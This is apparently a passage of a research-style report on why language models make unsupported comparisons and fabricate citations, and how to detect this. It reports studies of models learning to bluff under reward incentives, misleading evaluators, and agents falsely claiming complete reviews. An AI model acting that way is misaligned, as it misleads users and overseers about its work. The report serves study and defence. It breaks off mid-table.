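Abstaining always scores 0. With no penalty, the assistant should make both claims. With a penalty of 1, it should make only the claim about Tarnfield, and with a penalty of 3 it should make neither. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.)

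A guessed comparison is much more likely to be right than a guessed birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. But the mainstream benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined don't grade comparisons with unread documents. Their scoring could encourage such comparisons only if models carry over a habit of guessing from other questions, and nobody appears to have shown that they do.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses real conversations with users and is the closest of the ten to the owner's request. WildBench has a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10. An answer that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An assistant could therefore score lower for admitting that it hasn't seen Osmery's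 notice than for inventing a comparison.

### Two models on the same trivia test

Ranking models by accuracy can put a reckless model above a careful one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the preprint, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

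| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 points | −4 points |

On accuracy, o4-mini scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The comparison shows that accuracy scores can favor guessing, but because the two models differ in many ways, it doesn't show that accuracy-based grading made o4-mini guess.

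An experiment in the *Nature* version is more informative because it changes only the prompt. Normally, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When told that abstaining would earn nothing and that it should always make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

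This shows that a model can adjust its guessing to a scoring rule it is told about, but not that models learn to guess because of scoring rules they aren't told about. The proposed link between benchmarks and guessing is that developers choose training data and methods that raise benchmark scores.

In another experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this safeguard. But when each wrong answer lost a point, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

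### Example answers that the model could not have worked out

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations so that it learns to answer in the same way. Suppose the writer of one example has read both notices and answers, "Yours is clearer than Osmery's, which buries its deletion instructions on page nine." If the model has no memory of page nine and the conversation doesn't include it, the model has no basis for that answer. It can memorize the fact, but it can also learn to include a specific detail about a competitor whether or not it knows one.

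In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested a simpler version of this by fine-tuning language models on facts that were new to them. According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations first became less common, then more common. The experiment is now old, and it concerned facts rather than comparisons.

More recent tests compare copies of a model saved after each stage of training. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this with Tülu 3, a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked questions that a model should decline to answer, including some with false premises, no known answer or missing essential details. In one example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight.

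Fine-tuning and preference training made the model better at abstaining on most kinds of question. But on questions whose context lacked essential details, the category closest to an unread notice, abstention fell sharply during fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the example conversations contained too few such questions. If every example includes the documents needed for the answer, none shows an assistant asking for a missing one. The researchers didn't test this by adding such examples.

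Invented citations show a similar rise. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested 12 model checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, medicine and science. The questions concerned well-known publications, real but obscure ones, or ones that did not exist. For the obscure publications, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Across all the questions, most of the rise had happened by the end of fine-tuning.

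The low starting figure makes the models look less prone to fabricating citations before post-training than they were. One of them included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers before post-training, compared with 76% afterwards, so it had far fewer chances to fabricate one. Post-training taught the models to provide citations, but the rise in that figure doesn't show how much post-training changed the chance that any one citation was fabricated.

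Naboulsi's second experiment avoids part of this problem by changing the prompt rather than the model. Asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. In models without post-training, the share fell from 9% to 1%, although it rose in another such model added later. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised the share in post-trained models to only about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase.

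The exact figures depend on difficult grading. Naboulsi's automatic database checks agreed with hand labels only 46% of the time, so a language model with web search rechecked most of the citations. Under the scoring method registered before the experiment, the 74% becomes 57%, but the increase is still large.

If the payroll company's owner asks how the notice compares with competitors' notices, a model that has learned to supply whatever the user requests may supply a comparison, just as these models supplied citations. This wouldn't explain why the assistant brought up Tarnfield and Osmery when the owner asked only whether the notice was any good.

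### What raters can't check

Preference training may better explain unprompted comparisons. Developers often use people's rankings of answers to train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers. Suppose a rater sees the owner's notice and two assessments of it. In one, the assistant calls the notice clearer than those of two large competitors. In the other, it says the same about the notice itself but adds that it hasn't seen the competitors' notices. The first assessment seems better informed, and the rater has no document that contradicts it.

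If raters often prefer answers that compare things with sources the assistant never accessed, the reward model will learn to score such comparisons highly, and training will make the assistant produce more of them. Nobody has to intend this, and the raters may believe they are rewarding expertise.

Some evidence, much of it secondhand, suggests that raters reward confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on human feedback can amplify overconfident language. Naboulsi describes a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that found models trained with human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them, although nobody had trained the models to do so.

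Specific detail can also impress an evaluator who doesn't check it. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as how many there were, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The model gave the higher score to the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. This scorer is a stand-in for a careless evaluator and doesn't show what human raters do. If human raters behave similarly, naming two competitors could make an assessment seem better researched, as adding two citations would.

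The results above don't measure praise, so it is only an inference from raters' other preferences that they reward flattering comparisons. This inference is reasonable, because the owner wrote one of the notices and would presumably like to hear that it is better. When both notices are in the context, their contents limit how much the assistant can flatter the owner without making an obvious mistake. If the assistant hasn't seen Osmery's notice, nothing in the conversation contradicts the compliment.

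A tester could look for flattery by giving the assistant the same notice in every conversation and asking how it compares with Osmery's. The user would claim to have written the notice in half of the conversations and say that a rival wrote it in the other half. Any consistent difference in the verdict would then have to come from what the user said about the author.

Preference training has mixed effects. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces some false claims, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, it improved abstention on most kinds of question. Most of the rise in fabricated citations that Naboulsi reports came before preference training. The effect probably depends on whether raters can recognize the error, and a rater who has only one notice usually can't tell that a comparison is baseless.

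### Reinforcement learning and lost refusals

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To improve reasoning, developers often use problems whose answers a program can check. A correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. This is the same right-or-wrong grading that benchmarks use, but here it changes the model directly, whereas benchmark scores affect the model only through what developers do with them.

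Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of this finetuning on four small open models by training each on about 40,000 competition math problems. They also had another model make problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary condition. In one, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the model must identify it from the average of the rest, but the list's starting number has been removed from the problem. A model trained in the standard way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and gave a definite answer.

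The researchers tested four models on three sets of unanswerable questions, two of math problems and one of factual questions. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After the training, all four models refused less often on all three sets, and 11 of the 12 refusal rates were 9% or lower. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of word problems before the training and 8% afterwards.

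The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the point. Qwen's refusal rate after training was 85% instead of 8%. This is strong evidence that the training problems and the responses rewarded on them affect whether a model abstains.

However, an answer counted as a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in the box for its final answer. A model that explained which number was missing but left the box empty would have counted as a failure. The refusal rates may therefore be too low, and some of the decline could reflect a change in answer format.

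*AbstentionBench* used a broader definition of abstention, counting any answer that expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on the benchmark, which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They created some of the math and science questions by deleting everything except the final question. The model then lacks information it needs, like the payroll company's assistant when it is asked to compare two notices but given only one.

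On average, two reasoning models abstained from answering 24% less than the ordinary models they were built from, and they often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but it didn't make the model abstain more and sometimes made it abstain less. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

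Both reasoning models had learned by imitating worked examples of reasoning, so the 24% doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from the researchers' test of Tülu 3, which abstained less often after a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

Expressions of doubt also appeared more often in the reasoning models' written reasoning than in their final answers. This is some evidence that the models had detected the gap, although written reasoning doesn't always accurately show how a model reached its answer.

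### What the 2026 experiments add

The clearest newer test concerns rewards for answers that nobody can check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked small models to review short computer programs. A model could reply that a program was correct, which tests can't prove, or that it was buggy, but then it had to give an input that made the program fail. The model received a reward of b whenever it replied "correct", even if the program was buggy, and r when its input did make the program fail.

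Suppose the model finds a working input for a buggy program with probability p. Calling the program buggy then earns p × r on average, while bluffing that it is correct always earns b. Honesty should survive if:

p × r / b > 1

One of the models had a p of 0.735. If an honest reply and a bluff both receive a reward of 1, the ratio is 0.735, which favors bluffing. Cutting the bluff's reward to 0.5 raises the ratio to 1.47, which favors honesty.

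Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven setups, including logic puzzles and math problems. No training run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Most runs with a ratio below 1 did, though some just below 1 recovered because the model got better at the honest task during training. Too large a reward for the honest reply also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

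An unsupported comparison resembles the unchecked reply "correct". Suppose an assistant with a search tool earns 0.8 for an unchecked remark about Osmery's notice. It would earn 1 for finding and quoting the notice, but it succeeds only 70% of the time, so searching earns 0.7 on average. The ratio is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, so training would tend to favor the remark. These rewards are invented, and assistants have many more choices than the models in the experiment, but the calculation shows that training can favor bluffing even when the best honest answer earns more.

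Naboulsi's results on citations give less support to the idea that reinforcement learning is to blame. The odds of a fabricated citation were about 17 times as high after preference training as before post-training, and the final stage barely changed them. Two of Naboulsi's three model families were versions of Tülu 3, which in *AbstentionBench* became worse at abstaining during its final stage. The findings are compatible, because a model can become less willing to decline a math problem without inventing more citations. But they suggest that fine-tuning deserves at least as much attention as reinforcement learning.

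Other recent support is not fully independent. *KARL* (2026) states that standard reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes models more confident and less likely to abstain, but it cites 2025 papers for this claim and doesn't present it as a new result.

### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that models invent claims because generating plausible text is the only thing they can do, not because training rewards guessing. According to the paper, "guessing" implies that a model has an alternative, such as withholding an answer. On this view, rewards change the style of the text, but models still have to invent.

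But models can also generate "I don't know." GPT-5-mini went from declining most questions to declining almost none when the instructions changed, and Qwen's refusal rate depended heavily on one tenth of its training problems. Models also seem to have some information they could base a refusal on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to say so. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's setups, a simple measurement of the model's internal activity still revealed the right answer after the model had learned to bluff.

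The objection is stronger for comparisons from memory, because models have no known signal that reliably shows whether they remember a document well enough to judge it. Without such a signal, rewards can change how often the assistant abstains but can't teach it which comparisons to decline.

Another problem is that in Naboulsi's study, fabrication rose about as steeply for real but obscure publications as for well-known ones. Naboulsi had expected that if models invent citations because training rewards answers that look well sourced, the increase would be steepest for the obscure publications, which a model may try to cite without being able to recall them. Naboulsi concludes that the reward might cause fabrication but that the study doesn't prove it, since the models might have been following the instruction to provide citations.

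Training also rewards following instructions, so this explanation still involves incentives, but it calls for a different fix. If the assistant compares the notices because the owner asked it to, developers need to teach it that it can't fulfill some requests without another document. If it volunteers comparisons because raters like them, developers need to change what raters reward.

An experiment could test the second explanation. A developer would train two copies of the same model with the same prompts and similar raters. The developer would tell only one group of raters which documents the assistant had read, and ask that group to mark down comparisons with any other documents. These raters wouldn't need to know whether a comparison was true. If unsupported comparisons became rarer only in that group's copy, the experiment would show that what raters know about the assistant's sources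 affects how often it makes such comparisons.

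## How can these claims be detected?

A checker can usually find out whether Osmery's notice was in the assistant's context by reading the full conversation and the tool log, which lists every tool call and what it returned. Nobody can tell from the finished answer alone whether the assistant read the notice, remembered it or guessed.

### A five-step check

A person or a program can check an answer as follows:

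1. Copy out every comparative claim in the answer, including rankings and superlatives.
2. List the things each claim compares and the criterion it uses.
3. Search the context and the tool log for the text of each thing.
4. If the text is there, check whether it supports the verdict on that criterion.
5. Label the claim "supported" if text in the context backs it, "from memory" if some of the evidence is missing but the model reliably remembers it, and "unsupported" if the evidence is in neither place.

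In the invented example, the assistant's remarks about organization and record-keeping contain no comparative claims. Its remark that the notice is clearer than those of two larger competitors contains four, two about the clarity of the notices and two about the sizes of the companies.

| Claim | Evidence about the payroll company | Evidence about the competitor | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer than Tarnfield's notice | The pasted notice | None in the context, and the model can't describe the notice correctly | Unsupported |
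| Clearer than Osmery's notice | The pasted notice | None in the context, and the model can't describe the notice correctly | Unsupported |
| Tarnfield is larger | The owner's message | The model correctly recalls several thousand employees | From memory |
| Osmery is larger | The owner's message | The model correctly recalls several thousand employees | From memory |

To test the model's memory, the checker opens a separate conversation with search turned off, asks how customers can delete their data under Tarnfield's notice, and compares the reply with the real notice. A checker who can't do this should treat the claim as unsupported, because models are unlikely to remember an ordinary company's notice in detail.

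If the owner had also pasted in Osmery's notice, the checker would have reached step 4 and first had to decide what "clearer" means. A simple program can compare sentence lengths, but a person or a judge model has to read both notices to decide which one explains deletion better. If the notices contradict the verdict, the assistant has misread a source it had, which is a different error.

### What a text search can settle

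Step 3 doesn't need a judge model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used a text search to find which files coding agents (models that work through a task by calling tools) had opened during a review. A file counted as opened if at least one line found only in that file had entered the model's context. A file name or a command in the log did not count.

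A checker can do the same with sentences that appear only in Osmery's notice. Finding the address of Osmery's website in the log is not enough, because the page may have failed to load or hidden the text.

One matching line doesn't show that the assistant read the relevant part. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. If the claim is about deletion, the checker should therefore search for the section on deletion. Smyth and colleagues applied this stricter test to defects they had planted in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had entered the context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

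Steps 1 and 2 usually need a person or a language model, and any claim missed during extraction never gets checked. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract claims from scientific texts and found 62% of the reference claims in one collection and 88% in another. Comparisons are probably easier to extract, since most contain words such as "clearer" or "best". However, a comparison such as "among the strongest I have seen" doesn't include a source to look up.

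A text search can do only part of step 4. A program can require the judge model to quote the passages it relied on, and then search for those quotations. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation may not support the verdict. In *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), four language models backed their answers with quotations from supplied records. Even when every quotation matched the records word for word, only 49% to 73% of the answers were right, depending on the model.

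### Judge models and missing facts

A developer might skip these steps and ask a judge model whether the answer has any problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested how well judges do this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), using medical notes that an AI system drafts from a recorded consultation. The judge reads the transcript and the note and looks for errors.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and used 495 of the pairs for their main results. In 293 of those, they removed a fact from one note, such as an allergy the patient mentioned. In the other 202, they added or altered something. They tried eight judge designs, which varied in whether the judge had to look for missing facts as well as false ones, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

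Each of the eight designs was scored by how often the judge rated the flawed note below the correct version, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed note had something added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing.

In practice, a judge sees only one note, without the paired version to compare it with. The two designs that flagged the most incomplete notes (40% and 42%) also flagged 32% of the correct ones. Telling the judge to report omissions helped slightly, as did asking it eight times instead of once, but neither made it useful.

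Changing the task helped more. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which gave it something specific to search for. A version that used a separate call for each step flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the correct ones. A version that did both steps in one call flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the correct ones. Both still missed most omissions, and the researchers chose the rules for flagging after seeing the results.

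The judges in the main test also had to answer without reasoning first. One prompt's score on missing facts rose from 0.55 to 0.67 with reasoning, so a current reasoning model may do better than the eight designs.

The results apply only partly to unsupported comparisons. The assistant added the remark about Osmery, and judges were good at catching additions. But Osmery's notice is missing from the context and a basis statement is missing from the answer, and a judge given a general instruction to look for problems could overlook both omissions. Like the better-performing judges, the five-step check avoids this weakness by listing the things compared and then looking for each one. Human checks are still necessary because judge models also disagree with one another, as they did in the pilot study of partly covered questions.

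### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the error it looks for is rare. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain an unsupported comparison. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 45 of those 50. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 answers, or about 48, so 45 of its roughly 93 flags are correct.

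If p is the share of answers with an unsupported comparison, then:

share of flags that are right = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

| Answers with an unsupported comparison | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 40% | 360 | 30 | 92% |

The same detector could therefore score very well on a test full of unsupported comparisons and still be wrong more often than right in everyday use. A detector that performed like the single-call judge in the clinical study would do worse. If 5% of answers were affected, 18 of its about 77 flags would be right.

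Developers can reduce the false alarms by running the text search first and sending the judge only answers that compare something with a source missing from the context. The search makes mistakes too, for example when a tool translates or summarizes a page before passing it to the model, but a person can quickly check these cases in the log.

### Changing the name

A text search can't show whether a comparison comes from accurate memory or a guess. One test for guessing is to replace Osmery's name in the request with an invented company's and change nothing else. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) creates pairs of factual questions this way. If the assistant still calls the owner's notice clearer, it has given a verdict without evidence, and its verdict on Osmery may also be a guess.

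A tester who invents a name should check that nothing real already has it. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names and terms and kept only the results with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A small private firm could still have such a name, so the tester should also search company registers.

The wording of the request also affects the result. When Jung and Gonen asked six small models whether an invented term or name existed, the models treated it as real 16.2% of the time, compared with 33.4% when asked what it meant. The test request should therefore presuppose that the company exists, as a real user's request would.

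A model may also decline because a name sounds made up. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separates obvious inventions, such as "Karvistan", from plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It also includes real places with unusual names, such as Vanuatu, to check whether the model refuses those too.

An unchanged verdict is hard to interpret. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave small open models excerpts from US court decisions and asked them to pick the correct legal conclusion from five options. When the name of the precedent in the excerpt was replaced with "Doe v. Roe", no model changed its choice in more than 21.7% of cases, and at least one never did. The models may have ignored the precedent, or the rest of the excerpt may have been enough to answer the question. Similarly, an assistant that prefers the owner's notice to both Osmery's and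 an invented company's may be guessing both times, or it may remember Osmery's notice and judge it correctly.

A changed verdict doesn't prove much either, because the new name may be less famous. Rewording the question can also change a verdict. In a related test on human rights cases, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning, and the models changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of their verdicts. A tester should measure this background rate first and count only changes beyond it.

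Hiding a source's name is harder when its text is in the context, because a characteristic phrase can reveal the source. To check for this, *The Popular Get More Popular* removes the brand names from a product page and asks each model which brand the page belongs to.

### Removing or altering the source

If Osmery's notice is in the context, a tester can remove it, ask again and see whether the verdict changes. The tester can also simplify only the section on deletion. If the assistant still calls that section confusing, the verdict probably doesn't depend on the text.

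*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) applies this method to patient cases, deleting or rewriting one kind of evidence and then rescoring the same possible diagnoses. In its examples, removing information about the patient's skin lowered the score for lupus, a disease in which skin symptoms matter, but raised the scores for hernia and influenza. A changed score shows that the evidence affected the model's judgment, but the evidence may have been irrelevant or misleading.

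Deleting one passage at a time is also an imprecise way to find the evidence behind an answer. In *Jevidence* (2026), this method identified the right passage less accurately than a model trained on attention, which is how a language model weighs the parts of its context.

These tests can show whether an assistant used a source it had. They don't work on the original example, because Osmery's notice was never in the context and nobody can delete what the model learned about Osmery in training.

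### Asking the same question ten times

Repeated sampling needs neither the source nor access to the model's internals. The tester asks the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning. A refinement called semantic entropy, which *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then:

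entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Ten answers that all favor the owner's notice have an entropy of 0, and an even split between the two notices has an entropy of 1. The method assumes that a model without the evidence will give varying answers.

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026), Wu and Xiao tested this assumption with questions that a model can't answer reliably without a missing piece of text. In one, a contract requires a distributor to report unauthorized use of the "Trademarks", which the contract defines elsewhere as only the names on a particular list. A model that hasn't seen the definition may wrongly answer that the distributor must also report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list.

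For the main test, the researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and wrote 761 multiple-choice questions that depended on them. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered each question once without the definition and got 229 wrong. The researchers then asked each question ten more times. On 93 of the 229 questions (41%), the model repeated the same wrong answer all ten times. A detector that flagged any disagreement among the ten answers would miss all 93. A majority vote was still wrong on 142 of the questions.

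The method worked worst on familiar words with a special local meaning. The model got 44% of questions about these words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words with their usual meaning. For the redefined words, disagreement scored 0.56 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

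Asking a different assistant may not help much either. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

As with the request about Osmery, a model that lacks the text needed for these questions can fall back on what such texts usually mean. But the models had to choose one of four answers and couldn't decline or search, and other models had written most of the questions and answer keys. The study shows that errors from missing text can be stable, but 41% is not an estimate of how often this happens with comparisons. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), an older and smaller model gave identical answers in all ten attempts for about 12% of its hallucinations, but the task was different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

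Wu and Xiao also had the model write its own definition before answering. This corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%. Giving the model the real definition raised it to 97%. An assistant that first writes out what it thinks Osmery's notice contains would probably gain just as little.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The familiarity signals described earlier suggest another approach, looking inside the model for signs that it is relying on memory. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of nine open models with and without a Wikipedia passage in the context. They used the difference to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data, and scored between 0.71 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that used only the probability the model gave to the passage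 scored no higher than 0.60.

The result is weak evidence about any one answer. A model may have seen a passage in training and still take its answer from the copy in the context. The researchers state that their method doesn't identify the source of an individual answer. They also assumed that the training data included passages from before March 2017 and excluded those from after February 2018. The models date from 2024, so they may have seen many of the later passages too, and the method may partly detect a passage's age.

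Detectors of this kind can also fail on new material. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors performed nearly at random outside their training data. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), however, reports detectors that also worked on text written by other models. These results are compatible, because a detector may work on text from a new model but fail on a new kind of question. A detector trained on trivia would therefore need new tests before anyone used it on comparisons of privacy notices.

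The payroll company couldn't use these methods anyway, because only the developer of a commercial assistant can see its internal activity.

### Asking the model what it read

The owner can simply ask the model, "Did you read Osmery's notice?" Models can sometimes answer such questions well. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in single trials, small open models were almost always right about where material had come from, but the results changed when there was a delay between the material and the question.

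Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five kinds of review, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or looking for security problems in code, and asked them to report how they had done it. All the files fitted in the models' context, but in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the models left at least one file they had to review untouched.

Agents falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%. They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and touched every file in only 366. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all 366, fewer than half of their claims would have been true.

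The tasks were demanding by design, so the rates are probably lower for simple requests. Checking one notice against a short conversation is much easier than keeping track of a long review. Still, a "yes" to the owner's question is weak evidence, and the tool log is better evidence. A "no" is more useful than a "yes", because the assistant has little reason to deny reading something it has read.

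### Showing readers the evidence

Most users won't inspect a log, so some researchers have built interfaces that show the evidence beside the answer. PaperTrail divides an assistant's answer into claims and matches them to claims in a set of research papers. Readers can click on a claim to see the matching passage. The interface also lists the papers' relevant claims that the answer left out, and a colored bar shows how many the answer included.

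Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers at NASA. Each researcher edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler interface that linked sentences to source passages.

| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged | 0.73 | 0.75 |
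| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell by statistically significant amounts, but participants edited the drafts about as much as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues see a gap between what participants thought of the model and how they used it, and suggest that time pressure and the effort of learning the interface may have contributed.

The editing measure could also miss useful checking. It counts changed words regardless of whether the changes were right, so someone who verified a correct sentence and left it alone would appear to have relied on the model blindly. PaperTrail also labeled the answers in the chat, but participants were editing a separate draft.

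A simpler display for comparisons could show one box for each thing compared, containing the relevant text from the context. The owner would see the payroll company's notice in one box and nothing in Osmery's. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to process a new question, but a text search could fill these boxes almost immediately. Nobody appears to have tested whether an empty box would stop the owner from repeating the comparison to a client.

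## Do refusing and hedging fix the problem?

A checker can catch an unsupported comparison only after the assistant has written it. The assistant would do better to decline to compare, or at least to tell the user how little evidence it has for its verdict. Suppose the payroll company's owner pastes in the company's privacy notice and asks how it compares with Tarnfield's and Osmery's, but doesn't include theirs. The assistant has no search tool and doesn't remember either notice. It could reply in four ways.

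| Reply | What the owner gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal: "I can't compare these notices." | No false comparison, but no help either | The owner doesn't learn what is missing |
| Partial answer: "Your notice is well organized and states how long you keep records. I don't have the other two. Paste them in and I'll compare all three." | An assessment that the pasted text supports, and a way to get the comparison | The owner has to find two documents and may not bother |
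| Hedged comparison: "Yours is probably clearer than both." | A verdict and a vague sign of doubt | The assistant has no evidence about either competitor, and the owner can't tell |
| Comparison with a basis statement: "Yours is clearer than both, but I'm going by what large companies' notices are usually like. I haven't opened theirs." | A verdict and a reason to distrust it | The verdict is still unsupported, and the owner may repeat it without the warning |

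The partial answer is the best of the four here. The full refusal is just as honest but leaves out an assessment the assistant could have made properly. If the owner had asked only whether the notice was any good, the assistant could have assessed it without mentioning Tarnfield or Osmery, and wouldn't have needed to decline anything.

When the model remembers the other text well, as it may with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a comparison "from memory" is fine, and asking the user to paste in the book would waste their time.

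A basis statement can itself be false. The tool log can confirm "I haven't opened theirs", but not "I remember Osmery's notice well". Models often mistake familiarity with a name for knowledge, so a claim to remember a source deserves much less trust than a claim not to have opened it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, organizes the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant that falsely writes "I read Tarnfield's notice" is untruthful about what it did, and one that writes "yours is clearer"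 without qualification hides its uncertainty.

The guidance also covers missing information. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), under the new version the model should seek clarification as needed and, if a request is ambiguous, cover the possible meanings where it can. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in practice to the old one. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post on hallucination that, under the Model Spec, it is better to admit uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

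Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. The request about the three notices is fairly difficult because a model could defend the partial answer, the hedge or the basis statement as truthful about its uncertainty, so it needs some further reason to choose among them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It defines deception to include false impressions deliberately created through technically true statements or selective framing. This would include a model using "among the strongest I have seen" to suggest a review it never carried out. The constitution also treats excessive caution as a real problem, such as adding needless caveats or refusing reasonable requests over unlikely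 harms. This counts against both the full refusal and attaching a warning to every sentence.

Both companies' guidance therefore fits the partial answer best, but written guidance doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Five months after Anthropic published the constitution, Mythos 5 still sometimes made up missing files.

### Rewarding a model for declining

Training can make a model decline more often. As explained earlier, a reward that pays only for right answers encourages guessing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a reward with three values:

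- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for declining
- −1 for a wrong answer

A model that maximizes this reward answers when it has a more than 50% chance of being right. The training method compares the reward for each attempt with the average across the model's attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes two attempts, inventing an answer in one and declining in the other. If both earn −1, both equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. If declining earns 0 instead, the average is −0.5, so training makes declining more likely and inventing less likely.

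The same reward can also discourage needless refusals. If the model declines once and answers correctly once, the average reward is +0.5. Declining then scores below average, so training makes refusals less likely on questions that the model can sometimes answer.

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results when the researchers supplied retrieved documents with each question.

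| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
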